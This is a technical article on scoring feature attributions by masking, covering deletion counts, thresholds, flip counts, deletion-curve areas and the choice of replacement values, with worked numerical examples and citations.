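# Scoring Feature Attributions by Masking: Deletion Counts, Minimal Masking Sets and the Cost of Finding Them

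## Attribution scores and why they are tested by masking

A feature attribution is a list of scores for one output of a machine-learning model. Each score belongs to one feature of the input, such as a pixel or a word, and a higher score means that the feature mattered more to the output. Developers use attributions to debug models, and firms use them to explain decisions to customers and regulators. Dozens of methods produce such scores, and two methods often rank different features highest for the same output, so the scores need testing. Most automatic tests use masking. The tester replaces the highest-scoring features with a value meant to carry no information, such as a grey patch or a blank, and checks how the output changes.

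### Models, outputs and features

In attribution, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features, $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and returns a single number. Most real models return several numbers, so whoever computes an attribution must first choose which one to explain. For classifiers, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, which is the raw score of a class before a final step, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the class probability itself. With a language model, the output can be a whole text. To find which sentences of a supplied document led a model to its answer, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of generating that same answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words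 and word pieces that the model produces one at a time.

What counts as a feature is also a choice. In a table, it is usually a column, such as age or number of prior offences. In an image, it may be a pixel or a superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike). In a text, it may be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. Sarpong and Commey warn that comparing scores over pixels with scores over superpixels requires knowing the mapping between the two.

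Whatever the features are, the attribution is a vector of $d$ scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the ranking as the order of the features from the largest score to the smallest. Many methods give a negative score to a feature that pushes the output down. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) picks the top features by absolute score, which can include a strongly negative feature, and masking that feature would raise the output.

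### Three ways of making the scores

The gradient of $f$ holds, for each feature, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network yields all $d$ derivatives, so gradient methods need the least computation of any family. But a derivative describes the function only near the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving the feature from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, where the derivative is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients, a widely used refinement, averages the derivative along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by the distance $x_i - x'_i$. In this example, with $x' = 0$, the result is the full 0.993.

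Masking one feature at a time, also called occlusion or leave-one-out, requires no derivatives or access to the model's internals. The score of feature $i$ is the output on the intact input minus the output with feature $i$ masked. This takes $d + 1$ model evaluations, one for the intact input and one for each feature. The method can underrate redundant features. For example, a toy classifier might give a film review 0.7 points for negativity if it contains "dull" or "tedious" or both, and a further 0.3 if it contains "overlong". For a review with all three words, the output is 1. Masking only "dull" or only "tedious" leaves the output unchanged because the other word is still there. One-at-a-time masking therefore gives "dull" and "tedious" a score of 0 each and "overlong" a score of 0.3, although the first two words together contribute 0.7 to the output.

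Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, deal with redundancy by averaging. Start from a fully masked input and unmask the features one by one in a random order, noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are unmasked. Then

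$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the film review "dull" adds 0.7 when it appears before "tedious" and nothing when it appears after, so it gets 0.35. "Tedious" gets 0.35 as well and "overlong" gets 0.3, and the three add up to the whole score of 1. The price is computation, since the formula calls for the output on all $2^d$ subsets of features. Sarpong and Commey consider that generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and in practice people sample some of the orders or fit a regression to a sample of the subsets.

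### Rankings that disagree, and no answer key

On the film review, one-at-a-time masking ranks "overlong" first and Shapley values rank it last, though both calculations are correct. Changing only the reference input can also change the scores. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the reference $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With the reference $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference.

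Attribution methods also disagree on real models, and on a larger scale. Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on models for tables, text and images. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the 11 top-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text, and counted the positions where two methods had the same word. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the positions matched. This measure is strict, since two methods that pick the same words in a shifted order score zero. But the methods also disagreed on rank correlation, which is less strict. On a seven-column table of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for a number of inputs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a simple linear model to the outputs on many masked copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad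 (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements in their own work.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. That is fair, but it leaves a practitioner with several rankings and no way to choose between them, since in most applications nobody knows the true importance of the features. In the laboratory, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This tests the method on the planted word but doesn't show how well it does on a model trained without a planted shortcut.

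### Faithfulness and plausibility

Human judgement is a poor substitute for an answer key, according to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), because asking people whether the highlights in an image or text make sense measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A person cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Labels that people mark by hand have a similar problem, because they record what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use.

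In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road under the vehicle. An attribution that highlights the road is then correct, but a score based on overlap with a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

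Measurements also show that a plausible attribution is not always faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. On one of them, the reading-comprehension set MultiRC, it compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each word. Attention agreed better with the human markings (0.244 against 0.208 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that attention ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted answer by only 0.036 on average, hardly more than the 0.029 for words in random order, while removing LIME's top words lowered it by 0.213. On two of the other datasets, LIME beat attention on both measures, so an attribution can be both plausible and faithful.

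For language models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the passages that caused a model to make a statement and the passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, nothing in the document supports that statement, but the misread sentence caused it. A faithful attribution should therefore rank that sentence high.

### Removing the important features, or keeping only them

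One way to test a ranking is to remove the top-ranked features and run the model again. If those features drove the output, the output should fall. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with images in their deletion test. They set pixels to a constant value in order of decreasing importance and recorded the probability of the predicted class after each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do much the same with text, deleting the $k$ top-ranked sentences and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the original answer.

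A drop in the output after masking means little on its own, because almost any damage to an input may cause one. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore includes a control that masks an equal number of randomly chosen features. On every dataset, masking by attribution hurt performance more than masking at random.

The opposite test keeps the top features and masks everything else. DeYoung and colleagues give both tests a formula. For an input $x$ and a set $r$ of top-ranked words,

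$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $r$ on its own is the text with nothing else left. A good ranking has a high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency, because the chosen words alone should nearly reproduce the original output.

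The two results can differ when the input is redundant. In the film review, "dull" alone is enough for 0.7 of the 1 point, but removing it does not lower the score because "tedious" remains. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found the same pattern in the language model Llama 3 8B, which answered questions with the help of supplied passages. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full set of passages remained with only the top-ranked passage in place, and how much was lost with only that passage removed. The figures were 46% and 6% for the attribution method TokenShapley, and 50% and 75% for another method, TracLLM. A passage can also duplicate something the model learned in training, and that copy, unlike "tedious", cannot be masked. Removing the passage may then change nothing, even though it states the answer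 outright. Trinh and colleagues count the resulting near-zero score as a failure of the attribution method, but one could equally call it a correct report that the model did not need the text.

Deletion tests start from the real input and at first stay close to it, whereas insertion tests start from a blank, which is far from anything the model normally receives. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion for this reason. It also reports that the choice of test affects which method scores best. Its own method led on deletion, while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, did well on insertion, where spread-out attributions have an advantage.

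Masking also has weaknesses. Even a lightly masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange and not because the missing features mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of an intervention such as masking and that the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Most models have had no such training, so the result depends heavily on the replacement value. The test also doesn't identify a single true ranking. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan delivery routes, altering the stop with the highest score changed the network's decision in roughly half of all steps. Three attribution methods came within 0.02 of each other on this measure, although they highlighted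 different kinds of features.

Masking features together captures joint effects that scores for single features miss. The deletion count is the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must mask before the model's output falls to a set fraction of its original value, such as one half. In the film review, masking the first two words in the Shapley order lowers the output from 1 to 0.3. In the order from one-at-a-time masking, "overlong" is masked first, the output is still 0.7 after two words, and it falls below one half only after the third.

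## Defining the count: output, threshold and stopping rule

Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input with its $k$ top-ranked features masked. The deletion curve is the output $F(k) = f(x^{(k)})$ plotted against $k$, from the intact input at $k = 0$ to the fully masked one at $k = d$. For a threshold fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the deletion count is

$$K_\tau = \min\{k : F(k) \le \tau F(0)\}.$$

A low count is evidence that the ranking is good. On some inputs the curve never falls far enough to meet the threshold, so there is no count.

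The closest published measure is the Ablation Percentage Threshold, which Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) introduced in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* for models that forecast shop sales and household electricity use. They mask features from the top of the ranking down until the forecast changes by a set factor, then report the number masked as a share of all features. They set the factor to 10%, which means $\tau = 0.9$ for a falling forecast.

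### A model with four features

Suppose a model has four features, A to D. Its output is 0.6 if A or B (or both) is present, plus 0.25 if C is present, plus 0.15 if D is present, so the intact input scores 1. A and B are redundant, like "dull" and "tedious" in the film review, so one-at-a-time masking gives them nothing, against 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D, and the ranking is C, D, A, B (with the tie broken alphabetically). Shapley values give A and B 0.3 each, and the ranking is A, B, C, D. The two deletion curves are:

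| Features masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order C, D, A, B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Order A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

At a threshold of one half, the count is 4 for the one-at-a-time ranking and 2 for the Shapley ranking. The output stays at 0.6 or above while either A or B remains, so the count is the position of whichever comes later in the ranking. A random order gives an average count of 3.33, so the one-at-a-time ranking does worse than chance on this input.

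### Which output to measure

Taking a fraction of an output makes sense only if zero means that nothing is left of the quantity being measured. That is true of a probability but not of a logit. Adding 100 to the logits of all classes leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it raises a logit of 4 to 104, so the fall needed to halve it grows from 2 to 52. The definition fails for a negative logit. Half of −2 is −1, and the intact input already scores below that, so the count is 0 before any masking. Log-probabilities have the same problem because they are never above zero. Forecasts can have a related one. A fall of 10% is 2.7 degrees for a temperature of 27 °C, but 30 degrees for the same temperature in kelvin (300 K).

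The remedy is to measure from the output on the fully masked input:

$$G(k) = \frac{F(k) - F(d)}{F(0) - F(d)}, \qquad K_\tau = \min\{k : G(k) \le \tau\}.$$

The rescaled curve $G$ starts at 1 and ends at 0, and any constant added to $f$ cancels out. If the logit is −2 on the intact input and −6 on the fully masked one, the halfway point is −4. A drawback of rescaling is that $F(d)$ depends entirely on the replacement values. Rescaling also requires $F(d)$ to be well below $F(0)$. If a classifier gives "sky" a probability of 0.80 for a photograph and 0.79 for a plain grey square, a fall of half a percentage point counts as halfway.

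Comparing classes also gives a meaningful zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the plain logit, the probability and the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the margin, even if that amount differs from one input to the next.

The choice of output can decide whether the effect of the same masking looks large or small. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) switched off 15 internal features of the language model GPT-2 on a task where the model must pick the right one of two names. The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell by 10% on average, from 3.71 to 3.33. For a prompt with exactly these values, the odds of the right name fall by almost a third, from 41 to 1 to 28 to 1, but its probability, counting only the two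 names, falls by only about 1%, from 0.976 to 0.965. If the threshold is 0.9 of the original value, this masking is therefore about enough when the output is the logit difference, but far from enough when it is the probability.

Probabilities also make confident predictions look more robust. Lowering a probability $p$ to $\tau p$ requires the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to fall by

$$\ln\frac{1 - \tau p}{\tau(1 - p)}.$$

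Halving a predicted probability of 0.999 requires the log-odds to fall by about 6.9, while halving 0.6 requires a fall of only about 1.25. If every masked feature lowered the log-odds by 0.5, the count would be 14 for the confident prediction and 3 for the less confident one, even though each feature had the same effect. This difference matters when comparing counts across inputs or models, but not when comparing two rankings on the same input.

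For generated text, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Token probabilities multiply, so a 100-token answer loses half its probability if each token loses 0.7%. This makes a threshold of one half very easy to reach, so a stricter threshold or a per-token average would be more informative.

### The threshold and the stopping rule

In the four-feature model, which ranking is better depends on the threshold. Each row of the table below includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

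| Threshold fraction | Count, order C, D, A, B | Count, order A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 4 | 4 |

The one-at-a-time ranking scores better if the threshold is a fall of a quarter, because masking C alone achieves it. There is no theoretical reason to prefer a threshold of one half. Ozyegen and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose a change of 10%. They argue that too small a threshold makes the measure oversensitive, and that too large a threshold may be impossible to reach however many features one masks. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) also requires a set fractional drop, but measures it from the model's average output over many randomly altered copies of the text rather than from its output on the original text.

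Smaller conventions also affect the count. At a threshold of exactly 0.6, the order C, D, A, B has a count of 2 if reaching the threshold is enough and 4 if the output must go below it. When an output is that close to the threshold, rounding error can determine the count. If the curve falls below the threshold and then rises above it again, the first crossing is not the lasting one, and the definition above uses the first.

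Many studies do not check every $k$. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) removes tokens in steps of 5% of the text, because checking after every token takes too much computation. In a 200-token text, each step is 10 tokens, so a true count of 11 is reported as 20. *The Validation Gap* (2025) uses a similar search in the opposite direction, to find a small set of connections inside a language model that can do arithmetic without the rest. It starts with the 100 top-ranked connections, adds 20 at a time, and stops when the reduced model's logit difference is between 99% and 101% of the full model's. A step of 20 can also skip the target range.

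When the replacement values are random, the tester must decide whether to average the counts or the curves. Ozyegen and colleagues average the counts from many random draws. Averaging the curves first and then taking a single count can give a different result. Suppose one draw gives the curve 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and another gives 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0. At a threshold of one half, the counts are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2, but the average curve is 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and its count is 3.

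### Masking until the class changes

For a classifier, a natural place to stop is where the predicted class changes. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, call this measure Minimal Subset Deletion. If $m_c$ is the model's output for class $c$, the flip count is

$$K_{\text{flip}} = \min\{k : \arg\max_c m_c(x^{(k)}) \ne \arg\max_c m_c(x)\}.$$

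Their reason is that masking may change the prediction by sharply raising the output for another class while barely affecting the output for the original one. Earlier work on text used the same idea under other names. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses the term "switching point" and credits it to a 2018 paper by Nguyen. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still lists the average share of tokens removed before the prediction flips among the standard tests of faithfulness.

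Apart from ties, the flip count is the deletion count of the predicted class's margin at a threshold of zero. With two classes, it is also the deletion count of the probability at a threshold of $0.5/F(0)$. That threshold is 0.51 for a prediction made with probability 0.99 and 0.83 for one made with 0.6, so a less confident prediction flips after a much smaller relative drop. With many classes, either count can be the smaller. A probability that falls from 0.40 to 0.34 is no longer the highest if another class is at 0.35, though it is still far from halved. A probability that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 has lost two thirds of its value but may still be the highest if the rest is spread over hundreds of classes.

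Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example in which masking never changes the predicted class. A classifier judged the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 99.1%. Masking the three top-ranked words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the probability to 71.7%, and masking more words raised it again. The example therefore has no flip count, but at a threshold of 75% its deletion count is 3.

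Even where flips occur, they often come late. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) removed items by attention weight and by several other rankings, and many models kept their decision until a large fraction was gone. It points out that an explanation resting on hundreds of words at once is hardly transparent, even if no smaller set would do, which is a reason to report the count as well as the share of the input. The flip count depends on the model as well as the ranking. On a dataset called ADR, *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) found that flipping the decision required removing 77% of the tokens on average with standard attention, and 34% with attention rescaled by what the model had learned about each word for the task. The rescaling is part of training, so the two figures come from different models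 and the gap may not be due to better rankings alone.

### Masking a fixed number of features

Instead of fixing the fall and counting the features, one can fix the number of features and measure the fall, $F(0) - F(k)$. This is the comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues, who set $k$ to the average number of words that people had marked as evidence in the same dataset. For generated text, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the log-probability of the original answer $Y$:

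$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid x) - \log p(Y \mid x^{(k)}).$$

If the top-$k$ drop is at least $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the probability has at least halved, so the deletion count at one half is at most $k$.

A fixed budget requires only one masked input for a single value of $k$, but $k$ is hard to choose because it can change which ranking scores better. In the four-feature model, the one-at-a-time ranking produces the larger drop with a budget of one feature (0.25 against 0), while the Shapley ranking produces the larger drop with a budget of two (0.6 against 0.4). DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the drop over budgets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

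Budgets and counts can also disagree on real models. Ozyegen and colleagues compared rankings for a neural network that forecasts electricity use from six series over 168 hours, about a thousand values in all. Over the first 10 removals, the average drop in the forecast was 0.114 for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 0.086 for one-at-a-time masking with each series' mean as the replacement value. But lowering the forecast by 10% required masking 14.1% of the features in SHAP's order and 13.0% in the other. The budget covered only the top 10 features, whereas the count depended on more than a hundred. The second gap is small, so this suggests that SHAP was better at the top of the ranking and no better further down.

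Counting flipped decisions after removing a fixed number of features is a coarse measure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) removed internal features that a monitor uses to predict whether a language model needs a tool such as a search engine. For the model Gemma, removing 50 features changed the monitor's probability by 0.031 on average and removing 200 changed it by 0.146, but flipped decisions only rose from none in ten to one in ten. For GPT-OSS, going from 10 features to 20 left the flips at four in ten, while the average change fell from 0.431 to 0.384.

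Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared such measures. On the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", the share of tokens needed for a flip ranked LIME first among four attribution methods and one-at-a-time masking last. Sufficiency, which keeps the top words instead of removing them, ranked LIME last and one-at-a-time masking first. To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues paired real attributions with random scores for the same texts and recorded how often each measure rated the real one better. For the language model BERT, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of pairs and the flip share in 67.6%. For a smaller network, the figures were 75.5% and 64.0%.

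They suggest that one cause is that a flip depends on the model's bias between classes. If an empty text already gets the same class as the review, removing words is less likely to change it. The deletion count does not require another class to win, but this bias can still keep the output above the threshold. Ties are probably another cause. A test that removes only the top word and checks for a flip scored the real attribution higher in 8.1% of pairs for BERT. This is below the 50% expected by chance, which is possible only if ties count as failures. Deletion counts are whole numbers, so they will often tie on short texts.

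### The area as an average of counts

Averaging over every budget leads to the most common summary of a deletion curve, the area under it, for which Petsiuk and colleagues take a small value as the mark of a good ranking. The area and the deletion count have an exact relation. Assume that the curve never rises and that it runs from 1 to 0, if necessary after rescaling. Then the values of $k$ at which the curve is still above $\tau$ are exactly $0, 1, \dots, K_\tau - 1$. The count is the number of such values:

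$$K_\tau = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \mathbf{1}[F(k) > \tau],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A given $F(k)$ exceeds $\tau$ for a fraction $F(k)$ of the thresholds, so

$$\int_0^1 K_\tau \, d\tau = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} F(k).$$

The right-hand side is the area under the curve drawn as $d$ bars of width 1. (Joining the points with straight lines instead makes the area smaller by one half.) In the four-feature model, the bars for the order C, D, A, B add up to $1 + 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.95$. Weighting each count in the threshold table by the width of its threshold range gives the same total, $0.25 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.95$. For the order A, B, C, D, both sums are 2.55. A single deletion count is therefore the length of one horizontal slice of the area. The Shapley ranking's area is smaller by only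 0.4 because its lead of two features at a threshold of one half shrinks at lower thresholds and becomes a deficit above 0.75.

Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, object that area scores are hard to relate to anything visible in an attribution. They propose a count instead, the share of pixels one must add to a blank image before the network's internal response nearly matches its response to the original image. The identity also makes the area easy to interpret, because the area divided by $d$ is the average share of features needed across all thresholds.

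That average is easy to misread as the share of pixels that must be removed to bring the probability to zero. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27 and suggests that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer recognizes the bird at all. This is right if the probability stays near 1 and then drops abruptly to zero. If it fell in a straight line from 1 instead, it would reach zero only after 54% of the pixels were removed.

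Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the masked images close to real ones. Stopping the sum after $L$ terms gives the average of $\min(K_\tau, L)$. With the 15% limit, a ranking that would need 20% of the pixels masked to reach a threshold therefore gets the same score at that threshold as one that would need 90%.

The area also depends on the scale of the output. Replacing a probability with its logarithm stretches the low end of the curve, which changes the area and may change which of two rankings scores better. The count stays the same, provided that the threshold changes from $\tau F(0)$ to $\log(\tau F(0))$.

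*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same averaging to flips. It checks whether the prediction changes after removing the top $k$ parts of the input and averages the result over $k$ from 0 to a maximum $s$. If the prediction changes within that range and stays changed, the average is $1 - K_{\text{flip}}/(s+1)$, which is the flip count in another form.

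### The deletion game

Deletion curves were in use before thresholds on them. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) altered image regions from the most relevant down and, in a separate run, from the least relevant up, and scored an attribution by the area between the two curves. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned masking from a test of attributions into a way of making them. In their "deletion game", the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score of a class drop sharply. They give each pixel $u$ a value $m_u$ between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (intact) and look for the mask that minimises

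$$\lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f(\Phi(x; m)),$$

where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after blurring and $f$ is the probability of the class. Each deleted pixel costs $\lambda$, and whatever probability remains is a cost too. Starting from a blurred circle in the middle of the image, they improve the mask over 300 steps of gradient descent, with extra terms that keep it smooth. They also describe a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high.

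The formula contains no threshold, and $\lambda$ is an awkward substitute for one. In the four-feature model, with each feature either masked or intact, the best choice is to mask nothing if $\lambda$ is above 0.3 and everything if it is below 0.15. The best mask covers A and B if $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 0.3, and A, B and C if it is between 0.15 and 0.25. A and B form the smallest set that brings the output below one half, so someone who wants to halve the output with the fewest masked features would have to find the narrow range from 0.25 to 0.3 by trial. The formula contains no ranking either, so the game is to find a smallest masking set rather than to mask features in a given order.

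Thresholds do appear when Fong and Vedaldi compare their masks with other attributions. They cut off each attribution at a series of levels, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the box and measured the probability, rescaled by the values for the original and fully blurred images. (Their printed formula goes from 0 to −1, and adding 1 gives $G$.) For each attribution they then found the smallest box that suppressed the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, which corresponds to threshold fractions of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Their own masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four suppression levels. The test favoured their masks, which they had optimised to lower the same network's score with the same kind of blur. A box also includes every pixel between the important ones, so an attribution that correctly marks two distant spots gets a box containing many more pixels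 than it marks.

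## Choosing what replaces a masked feature

Most models require a value for every feature, so a masked feature needs a replacement value. The replacement should remove the information that the feature carried and leave an input that resembles the model's training data. An input that does not resemble the training data is called out-of-distribution, and being out-of-distribution can by itself lower the model's output.

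*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white ones. Setting pixels to zero turns them black, which on a photograph of a black cat removes little that the classifier relies on and may even raise its confidence. A photograph half covered in black is also unlike anything in the training set, so replacing pixels with zero fails both demands.

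### Options for images and signals

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) and *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compare most of the following options for images.

| Replacement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Sets masked pixels to zero, to a random colour, or to the mean or median colour of the dataset | The colour can itself be evidence for a class |
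| Image mean | Uses the average colour of the same image | Keeps the overall colour |
| Blur | Averages each masked pixel with its neighbours | Keeps large shapes |
| Noise | Draws random values | Adds texture that photographs lack |
| Shuffling | Moves masked pixels to random positions | Keeps the colours |
| Training patch | Copies values from a random training image | Brings in evidence for another class |
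| Interpolation | Extends the surrounding pixels inwards | Can restore smooth regions |
| Generated fill-in | Has a generative model paint the region to match the rest | Can restore the masked feature |

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) takes the replacement values from an adversarial copy of the input, which is the input plus a small change computed to make the model err. The paper compares these values with zeros and interpolation on six kinds of features from images, sound and EEG recordings of brain activity. The attribution method that did best with adversarial values was never the one that did best with zeros or interpolation. For the time course of EEG signals, a different method did best with each of the three replacements.

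Hsieh and colleagues argue that adversarial values are the least biased of the three replacements. Their more relevant evidence is that masking from the top and masking from the bottom agreed best on the order of the methods with adversarial values in 30 of 48 configurations, against 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. They caution that agreement does not prove a lack of bias. They also masked random rankings from the top and from the bottom, which should give the same curve, and found that the gap was generally smallest with adversarial values. However, the expected gap is zero for every replacement, because a reversed random order is also random, so any gap that remains is sampling noise. Adversarial values also supply misleading evidence instead of removing the true evidence, so the test partly measures how easily changing a feature can fool the model.

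### Options for text

The tester can delete a word, but that shifts the position of every later word and can leave the sentence ungrammatical. Many implementations therefore substitute a fixed token to keep the length stable, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the model's own mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces words with whitespace.

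Blocking attention leaves the word in place but prevents the model from using it. The other tokens keep their positions, and the text does not need to be tokenized again. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, change the attention mask so that no position can attend to the masked token. They masked up to 20% of the context this way for 350 questions to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The block has to apply while the model reads the prompt as well as while it writes the answer, because otherwise later tokens will already contain information from the masked token.

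*ICE* (2026) reports that measured faithfulness can differ by up to 44 percentage points between replacements. In 18 of 56 English configurations that deleted words, the attribution did worse than random baselines. *ICE* also tested infill with retrieved words, which makes the text less strange than deletion does. But retrieved words can keep some of the signal that the test is supposed to remove, which makes the attribution look less faithful than it is.

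### Why the two demands conflict

The features of natural inputs are correlated, so the visible features partly determine the masked one. A replacement that respects these correlations restores some of the masked information, while one that ignores them produces an input unlike the training data.

Picard and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first. But when the background is masked, a generative model fills it with new snow, so the classifier's output hardly changes and the attribution looks wrong. When the test later masks the dog, the model may replace it with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, one attribution selected scattered pixels and another selected a structured region, but the generative model rebuilt much the same picture for both, so they would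 get similar deletion scores.

Training patches have the second problem. Each patch comes from a real photograph but contradicts the rest of the image, and Blücher and colleagues found that the model's confidence in the original class fell steeply with these patches.

### A linear model with two best rankings

The best ranking for a deletion test can depend on the replacement values, even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, regardless of which other features are masked. The best ranking therefore orders features by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, largest first.

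Take $f(x) = 6x_1 + 2x_2$ at $x = (0.5, 1)$, where the output is 5. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 3 for the first feature and by 2 for the second. If both features have a mean of 0.4 in the data, replacing them with the mean lowers it by 0.6 and 1.2. With the output rescaled so that the fully masked input counts as zero, the deletion counts at a threshold of one half are:

| Ranking | Count with zero | Count with the mean |
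|---|---|---|
| First feature, then second | 1 | 2 |
| Second feature, then first | 2 | 1 |

Picard and colleagues prove a general version for the area under the deletion curve. When masked features are set to zero, the best rankings come from Integrated Gradients, RISE, one-at-a-time masking and the gradient multiplied by the input, all of which order the features of a linear model by $w_i x_i$. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when random noise between 0 and 1 is added to each masked feature instead, because the average change in the output is then $w_i/2$, regardless of $x_i$.

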